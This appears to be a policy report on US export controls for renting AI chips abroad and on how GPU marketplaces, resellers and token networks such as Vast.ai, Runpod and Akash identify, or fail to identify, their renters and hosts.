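BIS anticipated that a single operator might split up its chips, so the threshold also applies across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as "a unified whole". A digital link can be enough. The definition fits a cloud company with three buildings near the same city but is much harder to apply to a marketplace or token network with thousands of independent hosts.

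One can reasonably argue that some networks qualify. Machines can be digitally linked without a private cable, and the description does not mention common ownership. Software that sends each job to whichever machine is free is balancing workloads, whoever owns the machines. To a renter, the network may look like one large computer. It would also be odd if an operator with 5,000 GPUs needed a licence but could avoid one by selling its servers to 600 separate owners and renting them out through an app.

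On an ordinary marketplace, a renter chooses a particular machine from a list, and the machines' owners are unconnected competitors who do not pass work to each other or keep copies of each other's data. The description joins sharing, balancing and replication with an "and", which suggests that a common website and billing system would not be enough. It is also a stretch to call eight GPUs in a spare room a data centre. And if every host did belong to one linked facility, each might need a licence because hosts it had never heard of had rented to strangers.

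The arguments against treating hosts' facilities as linked seem stronger for marketplaces that only introduce renters to hosts. The answer could be different for a service that combines many hosts' machines into one cluster and moves work between them. A renter might also link machines without the platform's help, by hiring a hundred of them and running a single training job across them. The renter would then be using the machines as a whole, but a customer's actions probably would not make the hosts' facilities linked.

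Even if BIS adopted the broad reading, the "knowledge" test would still be an obstacle. A Chinese company could rent one server of eight H100s from each of 95 hosts, for a total of 760 chips, just over the threshold. Each host would see an account name and a rental worth about 1% of the threshold, and would have no reason to suspect the other 94. The platform could see all the rentals, but it may not own any chips or be the one transferring them. BIS requires the owner or operator of the data centre, or another party making the transfer, to get a licence for a later change of use. It could argue that the platform operates the linked facility, which would be easiest to argue against a company that assigns the jobs and hardest against blockchain software that nobody clearly runs.

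### Compared with a know-your-customer rule

To comply with the November rule, a large operator has to learn a good deal about its customers. If a newly formed Singapore company asks for 2,000 H100s, the operator needs to know whether the company has a Chinese parent. The company's Singapore registration is not enough to establish this, so the operator may need to trace the shareholders through several other companies, which is much the same work as the beneficial-owner check in the 2024 proposal.

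But these checks serve only to determine whether the rental needs a licence. The rule does not create a general register of customers or a reporting system for large training runs, and operators do not have to follow a standard identification program or certify to Commerce every year that they have one. Once an operator is satisfied that a customer is French and has no parent in a listed country, the rule requires little more.

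The rule suits the goal of keeping computing power from Chinese companies, but it does nothing about dangerous users from elsewhere. A group in Europe that wanted to train a model to help design a biological weapon would not need a licence under section 744.24, however many chips it rented. The rule also fits companies better than individuals. A person using a personal account has no headquarters or ultimate parent, although BIS could look at whether that person was renting on a company's behalf.

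The new provision also leaves a gap inside the United States, because it depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad and so does not apply to chips that have never left the country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article from 4 December, point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They can also rent from an American provider. The 2024 proposal covers almost the opposite set of sellers. It would require an American company to identify a Chinese customer renting 5,000 H100s in Texas, but would not apply to a Norwegian company renting out the same number in Oslo. Under the November rule, the Norwegian company needs a licence and the American one does not. Only the November rule is in force, so neither requirement currently applies to the Texas rental.

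Small sellers abroad are mostly outside both the proposal and the November rule. The proposal would not apply directly to a Polish company with 300 H100s, for example, and the company cannot reach the November threshold unless its machines are part of a linked group. It may still have to obey other export controls and sanctions, such as bans on dealing with named companies. But section 744.24 gives it no practical reason to ask where its customers' parent companies are.

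### How much computing power is involved

There is no reliable total for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, but known contracts and the reaction to the new rule give a sense of scale. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. At the price in Tencent's contract, which works out at $80,000 per chip, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s, more than 450 times the new threshold.

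The comparison is very rough, because the contracts may run for different lengths of time and some of the lost business may be due to the new restrictions on shipping chips to the five countries rather than the loss of Chinese tenants. It does suggest that the affected rentals are mostly very large. To rent the same number of chips in groups of eight, a Chinese company would need almost 20,000 hosts.

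Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. This pressure affects companies that need bank loans and regular deliveries from Nvidia, but it would hardly affect someone who already owns a few GPUs and rents them out through a website. Any chips that end up with smaller operators could also become harder to monitor, though a sale within Malaysia or Singapore may need a licence.

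Chinese companies have also obtained chips without renting them. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, not counting chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies use remotely. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Some of the difference arises because Taiwan records where a shipment goes next, while China records where the goods were made. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia, around $350,000 to $450,000, suggests that a large share is AI equipment. Smuggling on this scale would limit the effect of any rental rule, because a company refused a rental in Johor might buy smuggled chips instead.

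### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may give BIS a more direct power through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill covers foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet or a cloud service. Under the bill, BIS could control the access itself, including access to chips inside the United States, without having to find an export or a change in a chip's use.

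The Senate version is S. 3519, according to Crowell & Moring. The Act had not become law by early December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the measures still to come. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, also from SemiAnalysis, that it or something similar would probably move forward. They expected restrictions to tighten faster after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom they saw as the main defender of selling chips to China. Huang has since returned, but Nanos and colleagues do not expect the old policy to come back with him.

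The Act's effect on marketplaces would depend largely on the regulations that followed. BIS could set a threshold much lower than 12 million TPP, or none. It could also copy the existing threshold, which would add no checks on a customer renting a few servers from an American marketplace. Crowell & Moring lists platforms that offer remote computing among the businesses the Act could affect, and advises companies to prepare for more customer verification and more detailed transaction records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that the Act will require more KYC-style checks, because a provider cannot refuse restricted users without finding out who they are.

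The argument for controlling access is that a model trained in Malaysia is just as useful to the Chinese military as the same model trained in Shenzhen, so it makes little sense to ban selling a chip but allow renting it. BIS's stated concerns about such models include cyber-espionage and weapons development. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the cloud a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware.

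Patel and colleagues argue that letting Chinese laboratories rent chips outside China has advantages for the United States. American companies earn the profits, and Chinese laboratories have slightly less reason to switch to Chinese chips. American start-ups benefit from the research and open models that those laboratories publish. The US government can also watch what the laboratories are doing and cut them off almost at once if relations get worse. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions, but they think broader rules on where chips go, like those of the Biden administration, make more sense than this Act.

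Their best argument is that users can be watched and cut off, but it holds only if the data centre knows its customer and cooperates with Washington. That is plausible with a large American cloud company, but much less so with a chain of resellers ending in a shell company. Better customer checks would therefore strengthen the case for allowing rentals. The November rule could produce some of the same benefits, since BIS can attach conditions to a licence instead of refusing it.

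Controls on renting chips abroad, in Malaysia for example, also achieve less when Chinese companies can buy similar chips. The January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. By that month Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million, according to the Washington think tank IFP, although Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock.

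The voluntary reporting in the Cloud Security Act would be a milder approach. A company could keep a Chinese customer and still report its concerns, which is close to the monitoring that Patel and colleagues favour. But a marketplace that never asked who its renters were would have little to report.

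## How GPU marketplaces and resellers work and what they know about renters

In the ordinary course of business, a GPU marketplace usually collects a renter's email address, payment details and login records, and how much it could tell a government depends on what it collects. The host who owns the GPU knows much less and often could not name the renter. When companies resell computing power to each other, perhaps nobody knows both who owns a chip and who is using it.

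### Listing a machine

A small company that wants to rent out a server with eight H100s through Vast.ai opens a hosting account, accepts the hosting agreement and installs Vast.ai's software on the server. It then sets a price, a date until which it promises to keep the server available, and the smallest number of GPUs it will rent to one customer. If that number is one, eight unrelated customers could use the server at the same time, each under a separate contract.

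Vast.ai tests a server automatically before labelling it "verified". *Verification Stages*, part of its guide for hosts, lists requirements for memory, storage, the network connection, software updates and reliability. The label shows renters that the machine works but doesn't identify its owner.

Vast.ai looks more closely at owners who apply to become certified data centres, a status that brings a blue label and a higher place in search results. According to *Become a Certified Data Center*, an applicant needs at least five GPU servers in a professionally managed building. A registered business must own the servers, and the business's owners must verify their identity. Fewer than 10% of hosts have the label, according to *For Neoclouds*, Vast.ai's page for cloud companies with spare machines.

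Runpod, another American company, divides its machines into a Secure Cloud, in partner companies' data centres, and a Community Cloud, which individual hosts supply. It no longer accepts new Community Cloud hosts, and existing hosts must complete a KYC check, according to its *Community Cloud host program*. Secure Cloud has higher standards. Runpod's *Partner requirements* set a minimum of 100 kilowatts of GPU servers, enough for roughly ten servers of eight H100s, and Runpod checks a new partner's business health and past performance before accepting it.

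These identity checks all concern the supplier. A platform loses customers if its hosts are unreliable or steal data, so it has a reason to investigate them even if no law requires it. The proposed cloud KYC rules concern the renter, who poses less risk to the platform after paying.

### Renting it

A renter opens an account, adds a way to pay and picks a machine from a list. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Vast.ai may collect the renter's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP address. Renters can refuse to provide personal details, but they may lose access to some features. Vast.ai may check the details for accuracy, a weaker commitment than the 2024 proposal's duty to verify every foreign customer before opening an account.

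Renters learn little about their hosts. In *Vast.ai*, a SemiAnalysis review of the service, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe renting a machine in Czechia without being told who ran it. They could only guess at the provider by looking up the machine's internet address. Runpod's customers see a region and whether the machine is in the Secure or Community Cloud. In *Runpod*, the same reviewers report that some customers told them getting a good machine felt like spinning a roulette wheel. Runpod also accepts no responsibility for what Community Cloud hosts do, under a clause that the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas reproduces in *Runpod No Responsibility for Community Cloud Hosts*.

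The renter's job runs in a container, a package of software that shares the machine's operating system but normally cannot see other customers' files. Some cloud companies instead offer virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Both kinds of isolation protect the host as well as the renter. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (2026) mentions the danger that a stranger's job could put malicious code on the host's computer or get into local files.

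On Vast.ai, the renter connects directly to the host's machine, so the host's equipment handles traffic from the renter's IP address. The host can also see how busy the GPUs are. If all eight GPUs in a machine run at full power for three weeks, the host might reasonably guess that the renter is training a model. But an IP address usually identifies a network company rather than a named person, and Vast.ai has no established way for hosts to message renters.

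At the end, the platform keeps part of the renter's payment. Vast.ai advertises that hosts receive 75%. At October's average price, a day's use of eight H100s would cost $526, of which the host would receive about $395 and Vast.ai about $131.

That cut gives a marketplace a commercial reason to keep hosts and renters apart, because they could save money by dealing directly. The *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) of TensorDock, another marketplace, barred hosts from seeking customers' contact details in order to do business outside the platform. It also barred them from accessing a customer's data, or the machine the customer was using, without TensorDock's written consent. A host could ask to end the contract if it had documented evidence of illegal activity, but it would probably need the police or a victim to supply that evidence.

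Marketplaces also differ in who legally sells the service. On Vast.ai, each rental creates a contract on the terms of the host's offer. TensorDock's *Terms of Service* describe the company as providing the computing service, and hosts have a separate agreement with TensorDock. This could affect who counts as the provider under the 2024 proposal, which defines a customer as someone who contracts with a provider.

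### Subletting unused time

A company that rents 64 GPUs for a year but needs them for only nine months can leave them idle, negotiate with the supplier or sublet them. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* relayed secondhand reports of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them, but did not say how common this was. There was a severe shortage at the time, and half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out of H100s and H200s. Renters may sublet to reduce a loss when chips are plentiful, but they can also do so at a profit when chips are scarce.

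SF Compute, a San Francisco company, runs a marketplace where customers buy blocks of GPU time with deposited money or by card. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) allow customers to resell unused time on the marketplace with the company's permission, and forbid all other resale. A listing gives the price, dates, number of servers, region and type of machine, so a buyer can choose without knowing who is selling.

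SF Compute has accounts for both buyer and seller, although the two may not know each other. When a business opens an account, each person it authorises to use the account must also complete an application. A private sublet gives the original supplier no such record unless the tenant reports it.

In its terms, SF Compute disclaims any warranty about the "identity, character or conduct" of its customers. It may still check them, but it does not want to be liable to other customers if one has lied.

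### Selling another company's machines

A reseller can also put its own name on another cloud's service. One set of SF Compute's customer terms, headed "Applicable DO Terms", links repeatedly to the website of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, but calls the provider "SF Compute - Supplier". That name even appears in the middle of a web address, so somebody seems to have replaced DigitalOcean's name throughout. A customer who accepts these terms is probably renting DigitalOcean's machines.

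SF Compute's *Supplier Provided* terms for end customers also cover further resale, defining the customer's "End Users" to include intermediaries and "End Users of other End Users". The customer is responsible for what all these users do, and neither the customer nor its users may conceal their identity or contact information. The supplier can investigate suspected violations but does not have to. These arrangements would not automatically give DigitalOcean the final user's name.

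Runpod's GPUs are in partner data centres that it does not own, according to Sean (2026), in *What Does Runpod Do?*. When Nanos and colleagues tested one of its clusters, the machines came from FarmGPU. Vast.ai invites neoclouds to list spare machines on its marketplace for an hour, a day or a week between training jobs. A neocloud that carefully checks its own customers may therefore have its machines used by people whom only Vast.ai has dealt with.

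Suppose an owner in Norway leases 64 H100s to a cloud company in London, which rents them to a start-up in Singapore for six months. The start-up doesn't need them for the last two months, so it sublets them to a consultancy, whose client uses them to train a model. The owner knows the cloud company, the cloud company knows the start-up, and only the consultancy knows the client.

An investigator starting from one machine's IP address might need records from all four companies, in several countries. The search would fail if any of them had closed down or had only a false name for its customer. The owner could still cut off the machines, but it would have no way of knowing that it had a reason to do so.

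A GPU provider can use its reseller contract to learn who the end customers are. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs by the hour, offers resellers a lower price if they register each deal in advance. Under its *Reseller Agreement*, registration requires the end customer's full legal name. Resellers must also keep complete sales records, which GMI Cloud can audit, and get each end customer to promise that it is not subject to US sanctions.

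GMI Cloud uses the registration system for an ordinary commercial purpose, to give the discount to whichever reseller brought in the customer first. It also learns who the reseller's customer is, though it would not learn from the system whether that customer resells the compute. Suppliers can evidently collect names through a reseller when they have a reason to, and this takes little enough effort that GMI Cloud does it without any cloud KYC rule.

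### What sanctions checks can establish

Even without a cloud KYC rule, US sanctions limit whom American platforms can rent to. According to TrustAtlas' *OFAC Sanctions Screening*, US companies and their foreign branches may not deal with people on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list or with anyone in a fully sanctioned territory. (OFAC is the Treasury office that runs these sanctions.) Platforms' terms usually require users to promise that they are in neither group.

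Runpod's users must declare that they are not on a US sanctions or export-control list and do not act for anyone who is. They must also declare that they are not in, or controlled by anyone in, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or the Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine. Another clause excludes the government of Venezuela. ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* recorded these terms in July 2026. SF Compute's terms add Russia and Belarus and name the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign companies.

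China is not among the countries in either declaration, so a Chinese AI company could make both truthfully if it is not on a blacklist and is not owned by or acting for anyone who is. The data centre might still need a licence under the November rule if the company rented enough chips. The sanctions clause would not alert the platform to that, because it covers a different group of countries from the one that concerns BIS most.

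A user's promise doesn't prove that the user is telling the truth, but it gives the platform clear grounds to close the account if it discovers a lie, and it may help the government show that the user acted deliberately. A platform can also compare its customers' names with the government's lists. This will catch a listed company that registers under its own name, but a shell company formed last month is unlikely to be on any list. The comparison also depends on having the customer's real name, which an identity check is supposed to establish.

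### Cards, fraud checks and spending limits

Paying by card links a renter to the KYC check done by the bank that issued the card, and an investigator can ask the bank for its records. But the marketplace doesn't receive the bank's copy of the renter's passport. It generally learns that the card is valid and perhaps that the billing address matches. It cannot tell from this whether the cardholder is the person using the GPUs or, for a company card, who owns the company.

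A cryptocurrency payment may give the marketplace even less information about the renter. In November 2025, Nanos and colleagues found that Vast.ai accepted payments through Coinbase and Crypto.com as well as by card. A wallet address does not include its owner's name, but it can lead to a person if an exchange has identified the owner.

Platforms also look for fraud, mostly to avoid losing money. Vast.ai may compare accounts to find people using several names, and it keeps a history of changes to users' details in case it needs to investigate. These checks could expose someone who splits a large job among ten accounts on the same marketplace, but not someone who splits it among accounts on ten different marketplaces. Whatever a customer is training, a fraud team would have no reason to suspect them if they use one account, give consistent details and pay on time.

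Spending limits are probably more useful for noticing large AI projects. Runpod lets anyone rent a cluster of up to 16 GPUs on demand. A customer who wants up to 64 must request a higher limit, and reserved clusters, which last at least three months, go through Runpod's staff, according to Runpod's *3,200 Gbps Infiniband GPU Clusters*. Since 64 H100s are only about 8% of the November rule's threshold, Runpod can question a customer well before that customer reaches it. But it may ask only whether the customer can pay, and not who owns it.

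Some platforms can look at what a customer is doing once a job is running. SF Compute's terms allow it to monitor use of its marketplace and customers' data to investigate fraud, security problems or violations. Vast.ai may disclose personal information in response to a subpoena or government request. These powers could help an investigation that has already begun, but neither company promises to monitor every job.

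### What host vetting can establish

Data-centre certificates are not a check on customers. The two that marketplaces mention most are SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls for protecting data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Runpod requires its Secure Cloud partners to meet one of these or a similar standard for handling payment cards. Vast.ai calls them optional in one description of its certified status, but elsewhere tells neoclouds that they will "unlock" that status.

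An auditor who awards such a certificate has looked at how the company handles information and perhaps at who can enter the building. This is useful to a hospital that wants to process patient records on a rented GPU, but it doesn't establish that a customer claiming to be a hospital is one. Runpod's partners must keep its servers in a secure cage or rack and log everyone with physical access, but these logs don't identify the people who use the servers over the internet.

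Good security can leave a machine's owner knowing less about the customer. A hobbyist with a server at home could probably look inside a customer's container, even if the hosting agreement forbids it. A professional data centre has stricter rules about who can access its machines, and more to lose if it breaks those rules. Honest customers want this protection, but it means that any effective check on renters would have to happen when they open an account or pay, because the host will rarely be able to check later.

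### How many GPUs the marketplaces have

There are no good figures for how many data-centre GPUs marketplaces have in total. Nanos and colleagues report that Runpod managed more than 20,000 GPUs in November 2025, but they do not break that figure down by type, so it may include many gaming cards and older chips. Vast.ai has more than 10,000 listings, which also cover all types of GPU.

*GPU rental prices*, from overfeed.news, collects prices from Runpod and Vast.ai once a day and gives some idea of how many advanced chips are available at short notice. It shows these offers on Vast.ai on 14 November 2026. The last column assumes every offer was for a full server of eight GPUs.

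| Chip | Offers | GPUs, at eight per offer |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100 | 11 | 88 |
| H200 | 23 | 184 |
| B200 | 9 | 72 |
| B300 | 1 | 8 |
| GB200 | 8 | 64 |
| Total | 52 | 416 |

If the H200s count as H100s and the last two types as B200s, all 416 together would have a total processing performance of about 9.5 million, below the November rule's threshold of 12 million.

The true number could be quite different. Many offers are for fewer than eight GPUs, and one server can appear in several offers of different sizes. But Vast.ai's search shows only a small subset of its listings, and machines already rented may not appear at all. Certified machines seem especially scarce. In an undated testimonial on Vast.ai's site, a certified European neocloud with about 50 H200s said that only one certified server with eight H200s was available in Europe, and that demand from business customers was high.

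Runpod's revenue is another way to estimate its size. The company reported annualized revenue of more than $325 million in October 2026, according to Sean. At that month's average price of $2.74 an hour, this would pay for about 13,500 H100s running day and night. In June, Runpod raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Runpod hits $1bn valuation on $100M raise*).

The largest clouds do not publish comparable GPU counts, so the marketplaces' share cannot be calculated, but it must be small. Tencent's contract with one Japanese company covers 15,000 B200s, three-quarters as many GPUs as Runpod's entire fleet had a year ago, and many of Runpod's are probably slower. The AI cloud business that SemiAnalysis counted as delayed or cancelled after the November rule would pay for nearly eight times as many chips as Runpod had.

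Still, 13,500 H100s would take only about nine days to supply the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3. The obstacle would be getting enough of them in one place, with fast connections between them. Nanos and colleagues found that Vast.ai's ordinary container service did not support the standard tools for running one job across many servers, though customers can request a cluster. They considered Vast.ai mainly a service for individual developers and hobbyists. Runpod, by contrast, advertises reserved clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be about 13 times the November threshold, so at least one company with a community marketplace is also seeking deals large enough to exceed it.

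Some marketplaces have far more machines but much weaker ones. Salad, based in Utah, lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, according to Tom's Hardware. These are mostly useful for running small models, and training a large model across them would be very slow over home internet connections.

Resellers may outnumber marketplaces. *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026), a survey by an online directory, classifies 76 of 588 GPU sellers as resellers and 32 as marketplaces. Another 375 run their own infrastructure, and the directory has not yet classified the remaining 105. Of the 588 sellers, 157 run the network their machines are on. For the other 431, someone tracing a machine by its internet address would first reach a different company.

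## How token networks work and who could be held responsible

A token network uses blockchain software to do some of the work of a marketplace company. The software runs on many computers and keeps a shared public record. It can match a renter with a host and handle the payment without anyone learning the renter's name. But many renters go through an ordinary company's website and pay by credit card, and that company could check who they are. Some networks have far fewer GPUs than they have advertised.

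### Renting a server on Akash

Akash, founded by Greg Osuri, publishes a detailed explanation of how it works. An American company, Overclock Labs, does much of the work of developing the network and recruiting hosts.

To rent eight H100s for a day on Akash Network, a renter lists the hardware and software the job needs, sets a maximum price and posts the order to the blockchain with a deposit, according to Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle*. The order stays open for about five minutes. Hosts' software automatically bids on orders that suit their machines, usually within two minutes. This is a reverse auction, in which sellers compete by offering lower prices. The renter doesn't have to take the lowest bid and may prefer a host with a better record.

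When the renter chooses a bid, the network creates a lease that fixes the price and reserves the machine. The renter sends detailed instructions directly to the host, without putting them on the blockchain, and the job usually starts within a minute.

The deposit sits in escrow, an account the software controls. Akash sets prices per block, a batch of transactions the network adds to its record about every six seconds. Escrow lets the software track what the host is owed without transferring tokens at every block, according to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*. At October's average price, eight H100s would cost about 3.65 cents per block, or $526 a day, so a renter who deposited $600 and closed the lease after 24 hours would get about $74 back. If the deposit runs out, the job stops. Hosts also put down a deposit with each bid, which they get back when the bid closes.

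Renters on Akash pay in ACT, a credit worth about a dollar that they cannot transfer. Akash introduced it in March 2026 to keep prices stable while creating demand for its own token, AKT. When a renter pays $1,000 by card, Akash's website buys $1,000 of AKT on the market, the software locks it in a vault, and the renter receives 1,000 ACT. The host earns the ACT and, according to Akash Network's *Provider Settlement*, exchanges it for AKT at that day's price.

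Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* gives an example in which $1,000 buys 877 AKT at $1.14 each. If the price has dropped to $0.90 when the host converts the credits, the host is entitled to 1,111 AKT, and the software creates the missing 234. The host still gets $1,000 worth of AKT, but everyone else's tokens make up a smaller share of the total.

The blockchain records every order, bid and lease, along with both sides' wallet addresses. Anyone can therefore add up what a wallet is renting from all hosts on Akash, which no outsider can do on Vast.ai or Runpod. But a renter who wanted to hide a large project could create a new wallet for each lease. The host sees the address, the hardware requirements and whatever traffic reaches the machine. If the renter paid by card, the website has the payment details and the host does not.

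### How other networks differ

Other token networks sell different things and have different ways of checking that hosts do what they are paid for.

| Network | What it sells | Who sets the rules | How it checks hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | Computing power for the renter's own software | AKT holders, who vote on changes | Renters rely on reputation and optional audits |
| io.net | Virtual machines and groups of GPUs | The io.net company and a related foundation | Computing puzzles and uptime tests |
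| Aethir | Data-centre GPUs for AI and gaming | The Aethir company and a foundation | "Checker" computers test the machines |
| Render | Mainly rendering of 3D images and film | A foundation, after community votes | The customer inspects the finished images |
| Bittensor | Whatever each of its many "subnets" offers, including GPU rental and answers from AI models | Each subnet's owner, within common rules | Participants called validators score the work |

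These differences affect whether a cloud rule would apply. A film studio using Render sends in a 3D scene and gets pictures back. It doesn't choose the software that runs on the GPU, so this looks more like a finished service than infrastructure as a service (IaaS). For the same reason, a Bittensor subnet that answers questions with a particular AI model probably wouldn't count as IaaS, but a subnet that rents out bare GPUs would. The same token can therefore pay both for services the rule would cover and for services it wouldn't.

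io.net uses a token but has much in common with an ordinary marketplace. *Overview*, part of its documentation, describes central databases, a billing system and a company server that carries traffic between renters and hosts. The company is thus in a good position to keep records of who used which machine. Since October 2025, customers who want a whole physical machine instead of a virtual one have had to contact its sales team.

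io.net knows less about its hosts. According to *Device Onboarding*, they can sign up with a Google, Apple, X or Worldcoin account. To collect their earnings, they need a wallet that they control themselves, because io.net's payment system doesn't work with wallets held at an exchange. The reason is technical, but it makes it harder for investigators to trace a host through an exchange.

A host's machine must solve the puzzles, which take a lot of computing power, to show that its GPU exists and is as fast as the host claims, according to *Proof of Work*. This protects renters and the company from fake machines. None of the checks in the table, on io.net or elsewhere, establishes who the renter is.

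### Paying hosts for idle machines

An ordinary marketplace pays a host when somebody rents their machine. Some token networks also pay hosts for keeping machines available. io.net gives out new tokens every hour on a fixed schedule, and 95% go to GPU hosts and the rest to hosts of ordinary processors. To qualify, a host must pass the tests and deposit some of io.net's tokens as a stake. The network may confiscate part of the stake for misconduct.

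These rewards are a subsidy that token holders pay for, because new tokens dilute the value of the ones they already own. The subsidy helps a young network attract hosts before it has many customers, and it could also keep machines online when rents fall.

In this example, a host's GPU costs $0.50 an hour to run, excluding its purchase price. In a slump the GPU is rented 30% of the time at $1.20 an hour, so it brings in an average of $0.36 an hour. The network also pays the host one token for every hour the GPU is available. All the figures below are in dollars per GPU-hour.

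| Situation | Rent | Token reward | Running cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No reward | 0.36 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| Token worth $0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.11 |
| Token worth $0.10 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| Token worth $0.25, twice as many GPUs | 0.36 | 0.125 | 0.50 | −0.015 |

Without the reward, the host would switch the machine off. With the token at $0.25, the machine is worth leaving on, and eight such GPUs would make about $630 a month. If the token falls below $0.14, the reward no longer covers the loss.

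The last row matters in a glut of GPUs. If a network gives out a fixed number of tokens each hour, each GPU added reduces the reward for the others. Many owners of idle machines would join, so the subsidy per machine would shrink just when they needed it. The token price might fall at the same time, because a slump in AI would deter both renters and investors.

Akash normally pays hosts only for machines that renters are using, but it has subsidised some capacity from a community fund. In early 2026 Overclock Labs asked for money to keep 120 GPUs on the network for a year, at a total cost of $1.67 million. Its *PIP3.5* budgets $1.50 an hour for each H100, whether or not anyone is using it. Renters had used the network's H100s 59% of the time over the previous year. If that continued, the fund would pay about $2.53 for each hour of use.

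The same proposal shows how a falling token price can reduce the money available for chips. An earlier grant had set aside AKT to pay for 32 B200s, at an expected cost of $1,050,624. By the time Overclock Labs had sold the tokens, that part of the grant was worth $637,990, or 39% less. A reserve for price swings covered most of the shortfall. Overclock Labs decided to drop the B200s, which were still scarce and expensive, and asked to spend the money on keeping older chips that customers were already using.

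Akash's newer payment system is also vulnerable to a fall in AKT's price, because it stops issuing ACT if the AKT in its vault is worth less than 90% of the credits renters hold. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports that AKT fell from about $0.37 to $0.28 in five weeks at the start of 2026. If the system had been running then, credits bought at the higher price would have had only about 76% backing. Renters could still have topped up existing jobs with AKT, but without the stable prices the system was supposed to provide.

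### Advertised, verified and rented GPUs

The best-documented case of false listings occurred on io.net in April 2024. The network was about to give free tokens to its hosts, and people listed fake machines to get a larger share. This is called a Sybil attack, in which one person pretends to be many. Some used virtual GPUs, and others exploited leaked user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear on io.net's public list.

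The list showed more than half a million machines. io.net tested them and labelled 120,000 as verified, but people had gamed those tests too. Its founder, Ahmad Shadid, eventually put the number of real, active GPUs that could work in clusters at about 12,000, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. That was about one in forty of the listed machines and one in ten of those labelled verified. In The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, Shadid also described about 1.8 million fake GPUs suddenly trying to connect. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion the month before.

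io.net has since tightened its tests and required hosts to put up a stake. It has also had to exclude one type of processor from its rewards after people tried to add fake ones. A network that pays for availability will always attract this kind of fraud, because the host can earn money without any customer noticing that the machine is missing.

Akash offers a clearer view of how much people actually rent. The network has advertised more than 1,000 GPUs and an average utilisation of 60%. In the first quarter of 2026, it had an average of 334 GPUs available and 84 in use, according to TokenPost's summary of figures from the research firm Messari. Those figures put utilisation at about a quarter, although TokenPost gives it as 33.7%. Capacity had more than halved since the previous quarter, when several of the subsidised contracts were close to ending. Later in the year, AMBCrypto (2026) reported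 217 available GPUs, though it may have counted them differently.

If all 334 chips had been H100s, their combined processing performance would have been about 44% of the November rule's threshold. The actual figure must be lower because many were slower. Akash's 58 active hosts earned $253,250 from leases in the quarter, including leases of ordinary processors and storage. At October's rental price, this would pay for about 43 H100s running around the clock. Runpod's annualised revenue in October was about 320 times as large.

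*Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) puts total spending on computing over Akash's several-year history at $5 million. Training DeepSeek's V3, a large but now outdated model, would alone cost more than $7 million at October's price.

Akash is small, but Aethir and some Bittensor subnets deal in data-centre GPUs and could have considerably more capacity. A network's advertised capacity may include idle, duplicated or consumer machines. Rental income is a better guide to how much useful computing it provides, as long as the money came from customers and not from the network's own rewards.

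A token's market value is a particularly poor guide. DefiLlama's *Akash Network* (2026) valued all AKT at about $200 million in late October, nearly 200 times what hosts would earn in a year at the first-quarter rate. Buyers were paying that much because they hoped the network would grow.

### Trusting an unknown host

A basic objection to token networks is that renters send data to a stranger's machine, and the stranger might look at it. Osuri concedes in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that renters previously had to rely on the host's reputation, on audits and on the assumption that hosts had neither the time nor the motive to look. This was acceptable for a game server but not for medical records or a valuable AI model.

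Hosts on Akash publish their hardware and location, and some have passed an audit. According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, they lock up tokens only while a bid or lease is active, so a dishonest host has no deposit to lose when it has no active bids or leases. The same guide warns renters against running important services with unknown hosts.

Osuri's answer is confidential computing, which Akash launched in 2026. The processor encrypts the job's memory so the machine's owner cannot read it, even with full control of the operating system. Renters can request this by adding one line to their order. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute* still labels the feature experimental.

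But a renter who requests encrypted hardware needs remote attestation to verify that the host has supplied it. In remote attestation, the processor produces a signed report about the hardware and the software running on it. Osuri says that Akash is still building this into the normal rental process. The H100 is also weaker when a model is spread over several GPUs, because it doesn't encrypt the fast connections between them, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation does.

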